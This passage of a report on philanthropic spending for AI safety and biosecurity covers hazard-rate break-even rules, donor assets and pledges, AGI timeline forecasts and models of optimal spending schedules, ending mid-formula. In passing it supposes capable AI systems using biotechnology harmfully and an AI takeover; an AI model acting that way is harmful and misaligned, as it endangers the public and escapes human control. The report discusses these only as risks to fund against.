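# Spending early against near-term catastrophe, and how fast philanthropic budgets can grow without waste

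## Two questions about timing and growth, and the money at stake

Private donors fund much of the work to prevent two kinds of global catastrophe. AI safety aims to prevent harm from advanced artificial intelligence, and biosecurity aims to prevent pandemics from engineered viruses or bacteria. The largest donors in these fields hold far more money than they spend in a year, so they have to choose when to spend it. Some think a catastrophe could come within a few years. If they are right, money kept for the 2040s may come too late to matter, which looks like a reason to spend most of their money soon.

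Whether a donor should act on that depends on two questions that people often treat as one. The timing question is which year a dollar would do the most good in, if the donor could spend it equally well in any year. The growth question is how fast spending can rise before the quality of what it buys falls.

### A funder that wants more than it can use

An example with invented numbers shows how the answers to the two questions can conflict. A funder has $200 million left and spent $20 million last year. Its *spending schedule* is the share of its capital that it spends in each year, and an even schedule over ten years would keep its spending at $20 million a year. *Front-loading* means spending a larger share in the first years than an even schedule would. The funder cares about one catastrophe, and money can affect whether it happens only during a limited period, the *window*. The window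 closes when the catastrophe happens or the danger passes. The *hazard rate* is the chance that the window closes in a given year, if it was still open when the year began. In this example, the hazard rate is 20 percent and investments earn nothing.

Suppose first that only timing matters, and every dollar does 2 units of good whenever the funder spends it, as long as the window is open. A dollar kept for a year then has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 units, and a dollar kept for two years has 1.28 units. Nothing makes up for the loss, so the funder should spend the whole $200 million next year, ten times its last budget.

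The funder was right to want ten times the budget, but spending it all next year would be a mistake if too few good projects were ready. Suppose that next year the first $20 million does 5 units of good per dollar, the next $40 million does 2, and anything beyond that does only 0.5, because the remaining applicants have no experienced staff and the funder's own people have no time to check them. Suppose also that with a year's notice the field could hire and train enough people to use another $140 million at 2 units per dollar. If the funder spends all $200 million next year, it gets 100 + 80 + 70 = 250 million units. If it spends $60 million and keeps $140 million for the year after, it expects 100 + 80 + 224 = 404 million, even with a one-in-five chance that the second payment comes too late. Waiting does more expected good as long as the hazard rate is below 75 percent.

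The same example illustrates most of the remaining terms. *Marginal cost-effectiveness* is the good done by the last dollar spent. When the funder spends everything at once, its last dollar does 0.5 units of good while its average dollar does 1.25, so a good average is little help in judging whether a budget is too big. The *funding bar* is the lowest expected cost-effectiveness at which a funder still makes a grant. Here it should be 1.6, the value of a dollar kept for a year. *Absorptive capacity* is the amount a field can spend in a year before the value of the last dollar falls below the bar, which here is $60 million.

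*Waste* here means spending that does less good than the same money would do if the funder saved it for its best later use. The $140 million spent at 0.5 units is waste even though it did some good. *Adjustment cost* is the part of the loss that comes from speed. The drop from 5 units to 2 comes from the amount spent, and would have happened however slowly the budget grew. The further drop from 2 to 0.5 is adjustment cost, which the funder could have avoided by taking another year.

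The two questions are separate, but both answers affect the funding bar. A higher hazard rate makes a kept dollar worth less, which lowers the bar so that more projects clear it. At a hazard rate of 80 percent, a kept dollar would be worth 0.4 units, and the funder should fund the weak projects too.

Real funders rarely have such tidy units, though some set a numerical bar for their grants. Coefficient Giving, a San Francisco grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, wants each dollar of its global health grants to do as much good as giving $2,000 to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year, according to Forbes India. Such a number is much harder to produce for a grant meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely.

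How much money a funder can grant to projects above its bar also depends on how it looks for them. It can issue a *request for proposals* (RFP), a public call for applications to do specified work, either by a set date or on a rolling basis. It may first ask for an *expression of interest* (EOI), a short application, often a few hundred words long, that it uses to decide who should write a full proposal. Or it can do *active grantmaking*, which means finding or creating projects itself instead of choosing among applicants.

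### Money promised and money paid out

A *commitment* is money a donor has promised, and a *disbursement* is money the donor has paid out. Headlines often blur the two. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company behind ChatGPT, committed $25 billion in October 2025 but gave no time frame, as the Associated Press noted in WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. In March 2026 the foundation said it would give at least $1 billion that year. Its actual grants to community nonprofits in late 2025 came to $40.5 million, spread across 208 recipients by Observer's count, and it paid out $7.6 million in all of 2024. These figures are all accurate, but the largest is more than 3,000 times the smallest.

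Donors often put promised money into a donor-advised fund before any of it reaches a working charity. The fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, and the donor takes the tax deduction on paying in and recommends grants later. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the record of a public discussion in July 2026, two speakers disagreed about how much this matters. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, objected that these funds have no minimum payout and that their managers earn fees on whatever stays in. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, answered that they pay out around 20 percent a year on average, far more than foundations do. Reich accepted roughly that average but pointed out that the industry doesn't publish payout figures for individual funds, so a few quick spenders could be raising the average while many funds pay nothing for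 decades. He also noted that the OpenAI Foundation could legally meet its $1 billion pledge by moving the money into such a fund, though Berger doubted that it would.

The record of earlier promises gives some reason for caution. In 2010 a group of very rich people signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away most of their fortunes. Two advisers to technology donors call the follow-through "underwhelming" in Fortune (2026).

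### How a foundation sets its yearly spending

A private foundation in the United States must pay out at least 5 percent of its assets a year. If its investments earn about 5 percent above inflation, it can pay out that much and roughly maintain the real value of its assets indefinitely, so a foundation that wants to be permanent has little reason to pay out much more. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff 2026) puts average payouts at 5 to 9 percent a year.

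Other foundations spend down, meaning they pick a date by which the money will be gone. That date strongly affects how much they can spend each year. With $10 billion earning 5 percent above inflation and paid out in equal yearly amounts, a permanent foundation can spend a little under $0.5 billion a year. One that closes after twenty years can spend about $0.76 billion, after ten years $1.2 billion, and after five years $2.2 billion. Even the five-year plan raises the yearly budget by less than a factor of five. To multiply its budget by ten, a foundation must have started well below what it could afford, spend nearly everything within about two years, or have new money coming in.

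Spending down quickly also requires staff. Reich, who has spent years around wealthy donors, especially in Silicon Valley, observes that they want their giving to be highly effective, to finish it in their lifetimes, and to avoid having a large staff. He thinks they can usually have two of the three. He suggests they give large sums to organisations that already employ grantmakers, such as Coefficient Giving. This helps each donor but moves the growth problem to the organisation that receives the money.

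### Where the money comes from

The established fortune in this field belongs to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. In late 2025 their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion, and Moskovitz had roughly another $11 billion of his own, with more in donor-advised funds. Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of their grants. The couple say they want to give away the vast majority of this money as fast as they can, but Forbes India reports that they have trouble doing so because the fortune keeps growing. In a piece for Stanford PACS, Tuna says they are approaching "a spend-down rate". They also invested early in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and moved that stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. The stake was worth an estimated $500 million that November. According to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1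 billion in 2025 across all its causes and donors.

The OpenAI Foundation has a much larger pool and a much shorter history of giving. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the foundation received a 26 percent stake in the company, which OpenAI then valued at $130 billion. At the $850 billion company valuation that Ransohoff used in May 2026, the stake was worth about $220 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) still used the lower figure in October 2026. On either figure, the $1 billion planned for 2026 is less than 1 percent of the stake. Berger says the foundation is technically still a public charity, but he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation, subject to the 5 percent rule. At the May valuation, that rule would require it to pay out about $11 billion a year.

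Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, a date that KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Charitable money could come out of the company by several routes:

- The seven co-founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity. At the listing price that is $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.
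- Employees have pledged shares, and the company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give and one for each that newer staff give. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* passes on TechCrunch's estimate of about $23 billion in staff pledges and $53 billion in matching. Both depend on the share price on the day of the gift and on whether employees keep their word.
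- On 18 October 2026 the company announced a Public Benefit Fund with 5 percent of its shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 a share. The board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half. The fund is a limited liability company, so the foundation payout rule doesn't apply to it.

A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, puts the combined commitments at roughly 20 percent of Anthropic's shares, which is about $300 billion at the listing valuation. That value could fall with the share price. Very little of the staff money is available yet, because many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

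### The $40 billion projection

The most often quoted figure for this wave is about $40 billion a year, which Berger gave in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. It is a projection, as Stan (2026) rightly stresses in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Berger was describing what would follow if donors spent as fast as Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, had modelled in May, so the figure isn't an independent estimate.

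Her sum is short. She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its employees, about $370 billion in all, and assumed that the holders would like to spend 10 percent of it a year. That gives $37 billion, which she called "target annual spend" because actual spending could be a good deal lower. The result moves a great deal with the assumed rate:

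| Assets | Share spent each year | Yearly spending | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $370 billion | 1 to 1.5% | $4 to 6 billion | Reich's figure for past giving by the wealthy, in Asterisk |
| $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion | The legal minimum for private foundations |
| $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion | Ransohoff's main case |
| $740 billion | 15% | $111 billion | Ransohoff's high case, which she rounds to $100 billion |

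The top row is a little unfair to Ransohoff because Reich's rate is the share of their total wealth that rich people give, while her $370 billion counts only money already pledged or set aside. Reich's point was that pledged money tends to go unspent. He also saw how the estimate could be too low. Many of these donors expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though each forecast defines it differently. A donor who expects it within ten years has a reason to spend faster than earlier philanthropists did. Berger finds 10 percent "not a crazy assumption" but thinks a single number greatly understates the range of possible outcomes. With Anthropic at its listing valuation and the new fund included, the same calculation gives about $520 billion in assets and $52 billion a year.

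Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, according to Giving USA figures in Fortune (2026), so $40 billion would add about 6.5 percent. Ransohoff thinks American philanthropy as a whole could absorb $50 billion a year without much trouble, and that the harder question is whether there are enough projects these donors find compelling. The proportional increase could be much larger for AI safety and biosecurity. Nobody knows what share of the money they will get, and much of it is likely to go to health, poverty or workers who lose their jobs to AI. But 5 percent of $40 billion is $2 billion a year, as much as Coefficient Giving expects to give to all its causes in 2026.

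## The argument for spending early when catastrophe may be near

A donor who wants to spend most of a fortune in the next few years needs more than the belief that a catastrophe would be terrible. The argument rests on four premises:

1. The window may close soon.
2. Money left over when it closes is worth much less for this purpose.
3. The work takes time to bear fruit, so money has to go out well before the window closes.
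4. Donors can still spend extra money well now.

All four are matters of degree, and a short calculation shows how far they have to hold.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a funder keeps a dollar for a year instead of spending it. The dollar earns a return r and becomes 1 + r dollars. If the hazard rate is h, there is a probability of 1 − h that the window is still open and the funder can use them. Waiting a year therefore multiplies the dollar's expected use by

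(1 + r)(1 − h).

With a return of 7 percent and a hazard rate of 10 percent, a dollar saved for a year has an expected value of 1.07 × 0.90 = 0.963 dollars. The funder should spend now unless a dollar spent next year would do at least about 4 percent more good than a dollar spent today. With a hazard rate of 2 percent, the expected value is 1.049 dollars, and waiting is better even if next year's projects are no better than this year's. At a 7 percent return, the break-even hazard rate is about 6.5 percent.

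A 4 percent loss is small, and a funder that learns something useful during the year could easily make it up. But the losses compound. At a hazard rate of 10 percent, a dollar kept for five years retains 83 percent of its original expected usefulness, and at 20 percent it retains 46 percent.

The hazard rate is different from the size of the risk. Someone might think a catastrophe has a 50 percent chance of happening but can't happen before 2045. For that person the hazard rate is close to zero for now, and money invested at 7 percent would more than triple by then. Someone else might put the total risk at only 2 percent but expect the matter to be settled next year. That person would have to spend before then. The size of the risk and how far money can reduce it affect how much a donor should give to this cause instead of others, but evidence that AI is dangerous doesn't by itself show that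 donors should spend sooner.

The rule also assumes that r and h are independent, which is doubtful when so much of the money is in shares of AI companies. In an invented example, there is a 30 percent chance that AI advances very fast next year, in which case the shares triple and the window closes. Otherwise the shares lose a fifth of their value and the window stays open. The average return is 46 percent and the hazard rate is 30 percent, so the rule gives 1.46 × 0.7 = 1.02 and waiting looks slightly better. But the shares triple only if the money comes too late, so the expected amount the funder can use is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of today's holdings.

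A crash among AI companies is also a real possibility. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked a few informed people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on Claude's estimate of 10 percent and guessed that the true probability was higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would then be worth less anyway.

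### How soon the window might close

Forecasts of advanced AI made in 2026 differ by more than twenty years. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress, is at the early end. In the November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. By then, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

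These forecasters had shortened their timelines considerably in a few months. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is easier than the superhuman researcher, and is reached when a company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than April's. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the three, then gave a 50 percent chance of the superhuman researcher before 2029.

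The biggest cause of the jump in November was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for roughly four-fifths of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress that much by then. This is a lot of weight to put on one report, particularly as Anthropic redacted some of the findings behind it, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up its own development.) The group has also overestimated the pace of progress before. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run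 at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent.

A panel of experts and highly accurate forecasters, run by the Forecasting Research Institute and surveyed in April and May 2026, is at the late end. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI was 2050, conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's definition requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. That demanding definition explains some of the gap, but AI that can automate all white-collar work is also a demanding milestone.

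The panel's record is a reason to suspect that 2050 is too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and found that superforecasters, people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

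On the other side, Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the early forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks and that real work is much messier. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of research task its AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or the benchmark trends implied. But Naam has little data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

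The table converts a forecast between these extremes into hazard rates. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 25 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50 percent chance by 2034 and a 75 percent chance by 2045. The table assumes that the window closes when such AI arrives, and it spreads the chance evenly within each period. The last column applies the break-even rule at a return of 7 percent.

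| Forecast | Period | Hazard rate per year | Expected use of a dollar kept for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, middle of their range | 2027 | 50% | 0.54 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2026–2027 | 13% | 0.93 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2028–2034 | 5.6% | 1.01 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 2035–2045 | 6.1% | 1.00 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, reported by Lee | 2027–2050 | 2.8% | 1.04 |

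The middle forecast favours spending early for a year or two and is nearly neutral after that. The other rows strongly support opposite conclusions, but a donor can combine the forecasts, and even a small weight on the short timelines raises her first-year hazard rate considerably. Suppose she gives the AI Futures Project's figure an 8 percent chance of being the right one to use and otherwise trusts the panel. Her hazard rate for 2027 is then 0.08 × 50 + 0.92 × 2.8, or about 6.6 percent, which is at break-even. A quarter's weight on the early forecast would put it near 15 percent. If 2027 passes without the breakthrough, her hazard rate should fall again.

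In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case the decisive events come later. The need for a fallback is a reason for funders to keep some money even when the hazard rate is high.

### Why biological risk looks urgent

The case for urgency in biosecurity has much less forecasting behind it. Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team said in its 2026 call for proposals that it wanted to "spend more and spend faster", and expected to direct over $100 million in grants that year. It gave three reasons. AI could make it easier for malicious people to develop new biological weapons, and increasingly capable AI systems might themselves use biotechnology in harmful ways. Well-intentioned scientists could also cause a catastrophe,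 for instance by creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules natural life uses.

These are reasons to think the danger is growing. The team put no probability or date on any of them, so a reader can't tell whether the hazard rate is 1 percent or 10 percent. It's also less clear what would close the window. A pandemic that killed millions would leave the world exposed to the next one, so the window for preventing pandemics could stay open afterward.

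*Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests that the years before superintelligence may carry a high "state risk", a risk people face each year they remain in a dangerous situation. For example, early AI might raise the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic before much better AI produces the defences. On this view, funders can protect people in each of those years, and the case for starting early depends heavily on how long the protection lasts.

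### Protection that lasts and work that takes time

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a pandemic in each of the next ten years, after which better defences end the danger. A stockpile of respirators (masks that filter the air a person breathes) that lasts the full decade would cover ten years of risk if bought today and nine if bought next year. A funder that waits can buy 7 percent more masks, so waiting multiplies the expected benefit by about 1.07 × 0.9 = 0.963. This is the same loss as with a 10 percent hazard rate, even though the chance of a pandemic is only 1 percent a year, because waiting leaves one of the ten years without masks.

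Some work is useful only at a specific time. A test of one AI model has to be ready before the company releases the model, and a briefing on a bill has to be ready before the vote. If the vote is in 2028, finishing the briefing in 2027 gains little. The funder can wait as long as it leaves enough time to do the work.

How early a funder has to spend depends on how long a grant takes to produce results. If the window closes at the end of 2029, the funder has to make the grant for a three-year project by the end of 2026, and for a one-year project by the end of 2028. When the closing date is uncertain, a longer project is less likely to finish in time. If an open window has a 20 percent chance of closing each year, a one-year project has an 80 percent chance of finishing before it closes, and a three-year project has a 51 percent chance.

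Long delays between a grant and its results do not always favour spending sooner. With a constant hazard rate, a three-year delay lowers the value of this year's grant and next year's grant by the same proportion, so the break-even rule gives the same answer as before. The case for funding a delayed project now depends on the hazard rate around the time its results would arrive. Under Astral Codex Ten's forecast, a two-year project funded at the end of 2026 finishes at the end of 2028, and waiting a year to fund it moves the finish to the end of 2029. Waiting therefore adds the 5.6 percent hazard of 2029, while the high risk in 2027 affects both versions equally. Delay strengthens the case for hurrying when there is a deadline or the hazard rate is rising. When most of the danger is in the next few months, a long delay is mainly a reason to fund quicker projects.

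Forethought gives examples of how the choice of project depends on timing. If AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, outreach to school and university students is worth much less than if that happens in 2035 or 2045, because the students won't have time to do much. Detailed plans for reducing risk with existing techniques become more valuable.

### What leftover money is worth

Money left over when the period of danger ends is worth nothing if everyone is dead, but if the danger has passed, a donor who also cares about malaria can spend it on bed nets.

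Let v be the expected value of a dollar left over when the window closes, as a fraction of the good it could have done for this cause while the window was open. Waiting then breaks even when (1 + r)(1 − h + hv) = 1. With a 7 percent return and a 10 percent hazard rate, that happens when v is about 0.35. At those rates, a donor who thinks bed nets do half as much good as AI safety has little reason to rush, provided the window is likely to close safely. If the donor thinks AI safety does a hundred times as much good as bed nets, v is too small to make much difference.

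A more serious challenge is that the arrival of AGI might not close the window. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the case for spending most philanthropic money during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves AI. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times, and that AI workers could then make hiring much easier. If they are right, the dates in the table mark a time when money becomes more useful. With a tenfold return, the simple rule favors waiting unless there is more than a 90 percent chance that the money will be useless by then. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) goes further and considers spending even after superintelligence, on problems other than an AI takeover.

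In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give 5 percent of their philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, puts the right figure at 30 to 50 percent in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Over the three years from the end of 2026, Manifund's figure averages 10 to 17 percent a year. MacAskill's averages less than 2 percent, well below the payout the law requires of a private foundation.

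One of Manifund's objections is that other future donors hold AI shares too. Suppose a donor could give $1 billion now, half of this year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until the money has grown tenfold to $10 billion, the $100 billion a year that other donors are expected to give will also have grown tenfold, to $1 trillion a year, and the donor's share of the total will be about 1 percent. If a donor's impact is proportional to their share of the funding, the donor loses most of that impact by waiting.

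That model makes the harsh assumption that the number of good projects doesn't grow with the money. But the basic worry doesn't depend on any catastrophe being near. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) uses it to argue that money given before Anthropic's staff become donors will go much further than money given a few years later. The post also says the argument could go wrong if Anthropic fails, if the employees want to fund different things, or if a stock market listing takes a long time, though of these only the listing is now settled.

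Manifund's other main objection is that if a donor waits until AI can run a foundation and then hands it hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI safe, people may already have given up the influence they were trying to protect. This is the core of the disagreement over leftover money, because MacAskill's plan needs a period in which AI can do most of the work while people and their money still affect the outcome. Waiting could be very valuable if that period is long, but money kept for it is wasted if the period lasts only weeks or never happens.

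### Why a high hazard rate doesn't mean spending everything at once

The break-even rule compares single dollars, so it leaves out the falling returns that made it a mistake to spend the whole $200 million in one year. A simple way to include them is to say that the good done in a year grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. Suppose a funder has two years, and p is the probability that the window is still open in the second. If it spends x in the first year and y in the second, the expected good is √x + p√y. The last dollar spent in the first year adds 1/(2√x), and the last dollar kept for the second adds p/(2√y). At the best split these are equal, because otherwise the funder could do better by moving a dollar from one year to the other. That gives

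x / y = 1 / p².

If p is 0.8, the funder should spend 61 percent of the money in the first year, or 1.56 times as much as in the second. If p is 0.5, it should spend 80 percent in the first year, or four times as much as in the second. These figures leave out interest. A 7 percent return lowers the 61 percent to about 59 percent.

Suppose a funder has $100 million and faces a 50 percent chance that the window closes after the first year. Spending everything in the first year does 10 units of good. Splitting the money evenly across both years does an expected 10.6 units, and the best split does 11.2. Even at this level of risk, spending everything at once does worse than an even split. With p at 0.8, the even split gives 12.7 and the best split 12.8, a negligible difference.

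These conclusions assume that the good done grows with the square root of spending. If every dollar did the same amount of good, the funder should spend everything in the first year. If returns diminished faster than the square root implies, the best split would be closer to even. The premise that donors can still spend extra money well is therefore a claim about how quickly returns diminish, and people who agree about the date of AGI can disagree about it. MacAskill sees current opportunities worth perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Manifund replies that the 2026 elections alone will absorb $20 billion, and that grants made now create organisations that can use more money later.

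### Whether to aim at the early scenarios

Some people go further and argue that funders should concentrate on scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely. Which scenarios to prepare for is a separate question from when to spend. For example, a funder could spend heavily this year to train schoolchildren for a transition in 2045.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) made the classic version of this argument in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*. If AI comes early, only those already working on making it safe can help, so one more person makes a bigger difference than if AI comes late, when many people will have had decades to work on the problem. Cotton-Barratt defined "soon" as within twenty years and "later" as the fifty years after that.

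He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, even to within a factor of ten. In that case the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the work done, and the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1 divided by the total. If ten times as much work will go into a problem, an extra unit does a tenth as much good. The value of work on the soon problem, relative to work on the later one, is then the product of three ratios:

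- **Likelihood:** how probable AI soon is compared with AI later. The median estimate among researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was 0.22.
- **Relevance:** how well today's work fits each problem, since people can see the near future more clearly. The median was 1.5.
- **Crowding:** how much more work the later problem will receive in total. The median was 10.

Multiplying these gives 3.3, so work on the sooner problem comes out about three times as valuable, despite being less likely to matter. But this assumes that work done today doesn't attract more work in the future. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that all work grows exponentially from what already exists, so that adding 1 percent to the work done so far leaves the total 1 percent higher forever. A comparison of past work, with a median estimate of 3, then replaces the crowding ratio. The result is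 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the later problem about 50 percent more valuable.

Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models and took them as weak support for doing more about early scenarios. The support is indeed weak, because the estimates for each ratio came from only five to eight people and varied enormously. In the first model, multiplying the lowest estimates gives 0.12 and multiplying the highest gives 153. The likelihood ratio is also out of date. In 2015 he wrote that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later, which many forecasters would now dispute. A higher likelihood of early AI strengthens the case for early scenarios in both models, though the new money going into AI safety may have changed the crowding ratio too.

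Forethought compares three dates for the full automation of AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It accepts that the early scenario is more neglected and probably more dangerous, but also considers how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, which Cotton-Barratt left out. A very fast transition in 2027 might let a handful of people seize power. A transition in 2045 might give authoritarian governments more control. Two Forethought researchers made rough estimates, and both found the future most valuable in the 2035 scenario, one by 29 percent over 2027 and the other by 54 percent. If these estimates are right, someone should focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk of takeover by at least that much more than they could for 2035. The researchers warn that they might have given different numbers on another day.

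Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policy experts who can start immediately may well pass this test, but it doubts that funders do. With so little time, people would be in short supply, and it would be hard to find good uses for tens of billions of dollars before the end of 2027. It therefore advises funders who want to prevent a takeover to aim closer to 2035.

This contradicts Cotton-Barratt less than it appears to, because he was measuring extra work, and a dollar adds no work if there is nobody to hire with it. Even if an extra dollar is worth more in the later scenario, an extra researcher could be worth more in the early one.

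Forethought also set aside how likely each scenario is, which can change the answer. If a donor thinks 2027 is twice as likely as 2035, money aimed at 2027 is as valuable as money aimed at 2035 even if it reduces the risk only 65 to 77 percent as much. The November forecasts therefore strengthen the case for spending on the early scenario, but only for grants that can produce results within months.

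## Mathematical models of the best spending schedule

A funder can use the break-even rule to judge whether a dollar does more good this year or next, but not to decide what share of its capital to spend. That decision requires a model with diminishing returns, an uncertain date for AGI, and growth on the money not yet spent. In the published models, the best spending rate ranges from zero to 35 percent of capital a year, and a few assumptions account for most of the variation.

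### A research target of unknown size

Michael Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses the simplest of these models to test whether shorter timelines call for faster spending, as intuition suggests, once investment growth is included. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for AI safety. Once a decade, it decides how much to spend on research and invests the rest. AGI arrives at an unknown date. If the research done by then falls short of a required amount, which is also unknown, everyone dies. If there is enough research, the AGI is friendly and the funder can spend its remaining money on other good things.

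The model has six inputs. Two are the starting capital and the investment return. The other four are a median and a standard deviation for the date of AGI, and the same pair for the amount of research needed. Dickens gives both unknowns a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so either could turn out to be many times its median. In outline, the funder chooses its spending in each decade to maximise the sum, over all decades in the next two centuries, of

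(chance AGI arrives in that decade) × (chance the research so far is enough) × log(capital left).

If the median date for AGI is around 2050, under the best schedule the funder spends nothing while AGI is very unlikely, then about 30 percent of capital per decade, or 3 percent a year, in the decades around the median. If the median date passes without AGI, spending falls. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and about 1 percent a year after that. With a median one decade away, the funder spends 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year afterward.

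Spending 5 percent a year means spending about half the fund in a decade, because Dickens converts decades to years by simple division. The rate is not higher, despite a 50 percent chance of AGI within ten years, partly because the distributions are wide. If the standard deviation of the AGI date is a factor of three, a ten-year median still leaves a 16 percent chance that AGI takes more than thirty years, and the funder wants money for that case. If the research needed is uncertain by a factor of ten, doubling all the research ever done raises the chance of success by at most 12 percentage points.

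The biggest reason is probably the last term in the formula, which gives value to leftover money. In an earlier draft, Dickens gave leftover money no value, and the best schedule then spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. He changed this because he thought it made the question trivial, since a funder whose money has only one use should obviously spend a lot on it. But the change goes far in the other direction. If friendly AGI would protect people from later catastrophes, surviving is worth so much that the size of the fund afterward hardly matters. In the formula, it matters a good deal, by an amount that depends on the unit of money. Surviving with $5 billion is worth 30 percent less than surviving with $10 billion if money is counted in billions (log 5 is 1.61 and log 10 is 2.30), but only 7.5 percent less if it is counted in millions.

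So the 5 percent depends largely on how much leftover money is worth, which is v in the extended break-even rule. Dickens calls this a toy model and doesn't believe its numbers. Its more robust result is that shorter timelines raised the best spending rate in both versions.

### Money, research and influence

Cook and Corlouer (2022) present a much more detailed model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing suffering on a vast scale. Their model also has one funder who controls all the money for AI safety, but this funder can buy two things, research and influence. *Research* covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. *Influence* is the degree of control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or laws.

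The model tracks three stocks: money M, research R and influence I. The funder spends x a year on research and y a year on influence. With Cook's best guesses filled in and money counted in millions of dollars, the stocks change like this:

dM/dt = rM − x − y

dR/dt = x^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c · y^0.2 · I^0.3 − 0.25I

The first line of the model tracks money like a bank balance, with a growth rate r that starts at 20 percent a year and falls toward 8.5 percent over about a decade. The 20 percent comes from the growth in money committed to effective altruism, the movement behind much of this giving, so it includes money from new donors as well as investment returns.

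The exponents 0.3 and 0.2 in the other two lines produce steeply diminishing returns. Ten times the spending on research only doubles the research added in a year, and ten times the spending on influence adds 58 percent more. Research goes out of date slowly, at 3 percent a year, while influence has a half-life of under three years because the companies that matter keep changing. The term I^0.3 makes influence easier to gain when there is already more of it. The factor c makes it harder to gain over time, because c falls as competition increases. Cook guessed that a dollar bought 60 percent as much influence in 2022 as in 2015 and would eventually buy 2 percent as much.

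Research and influence combine into a single number for preparedness:

S = (g · R^0.3 + (1 − g) · I^0.3)^(1/0.3)

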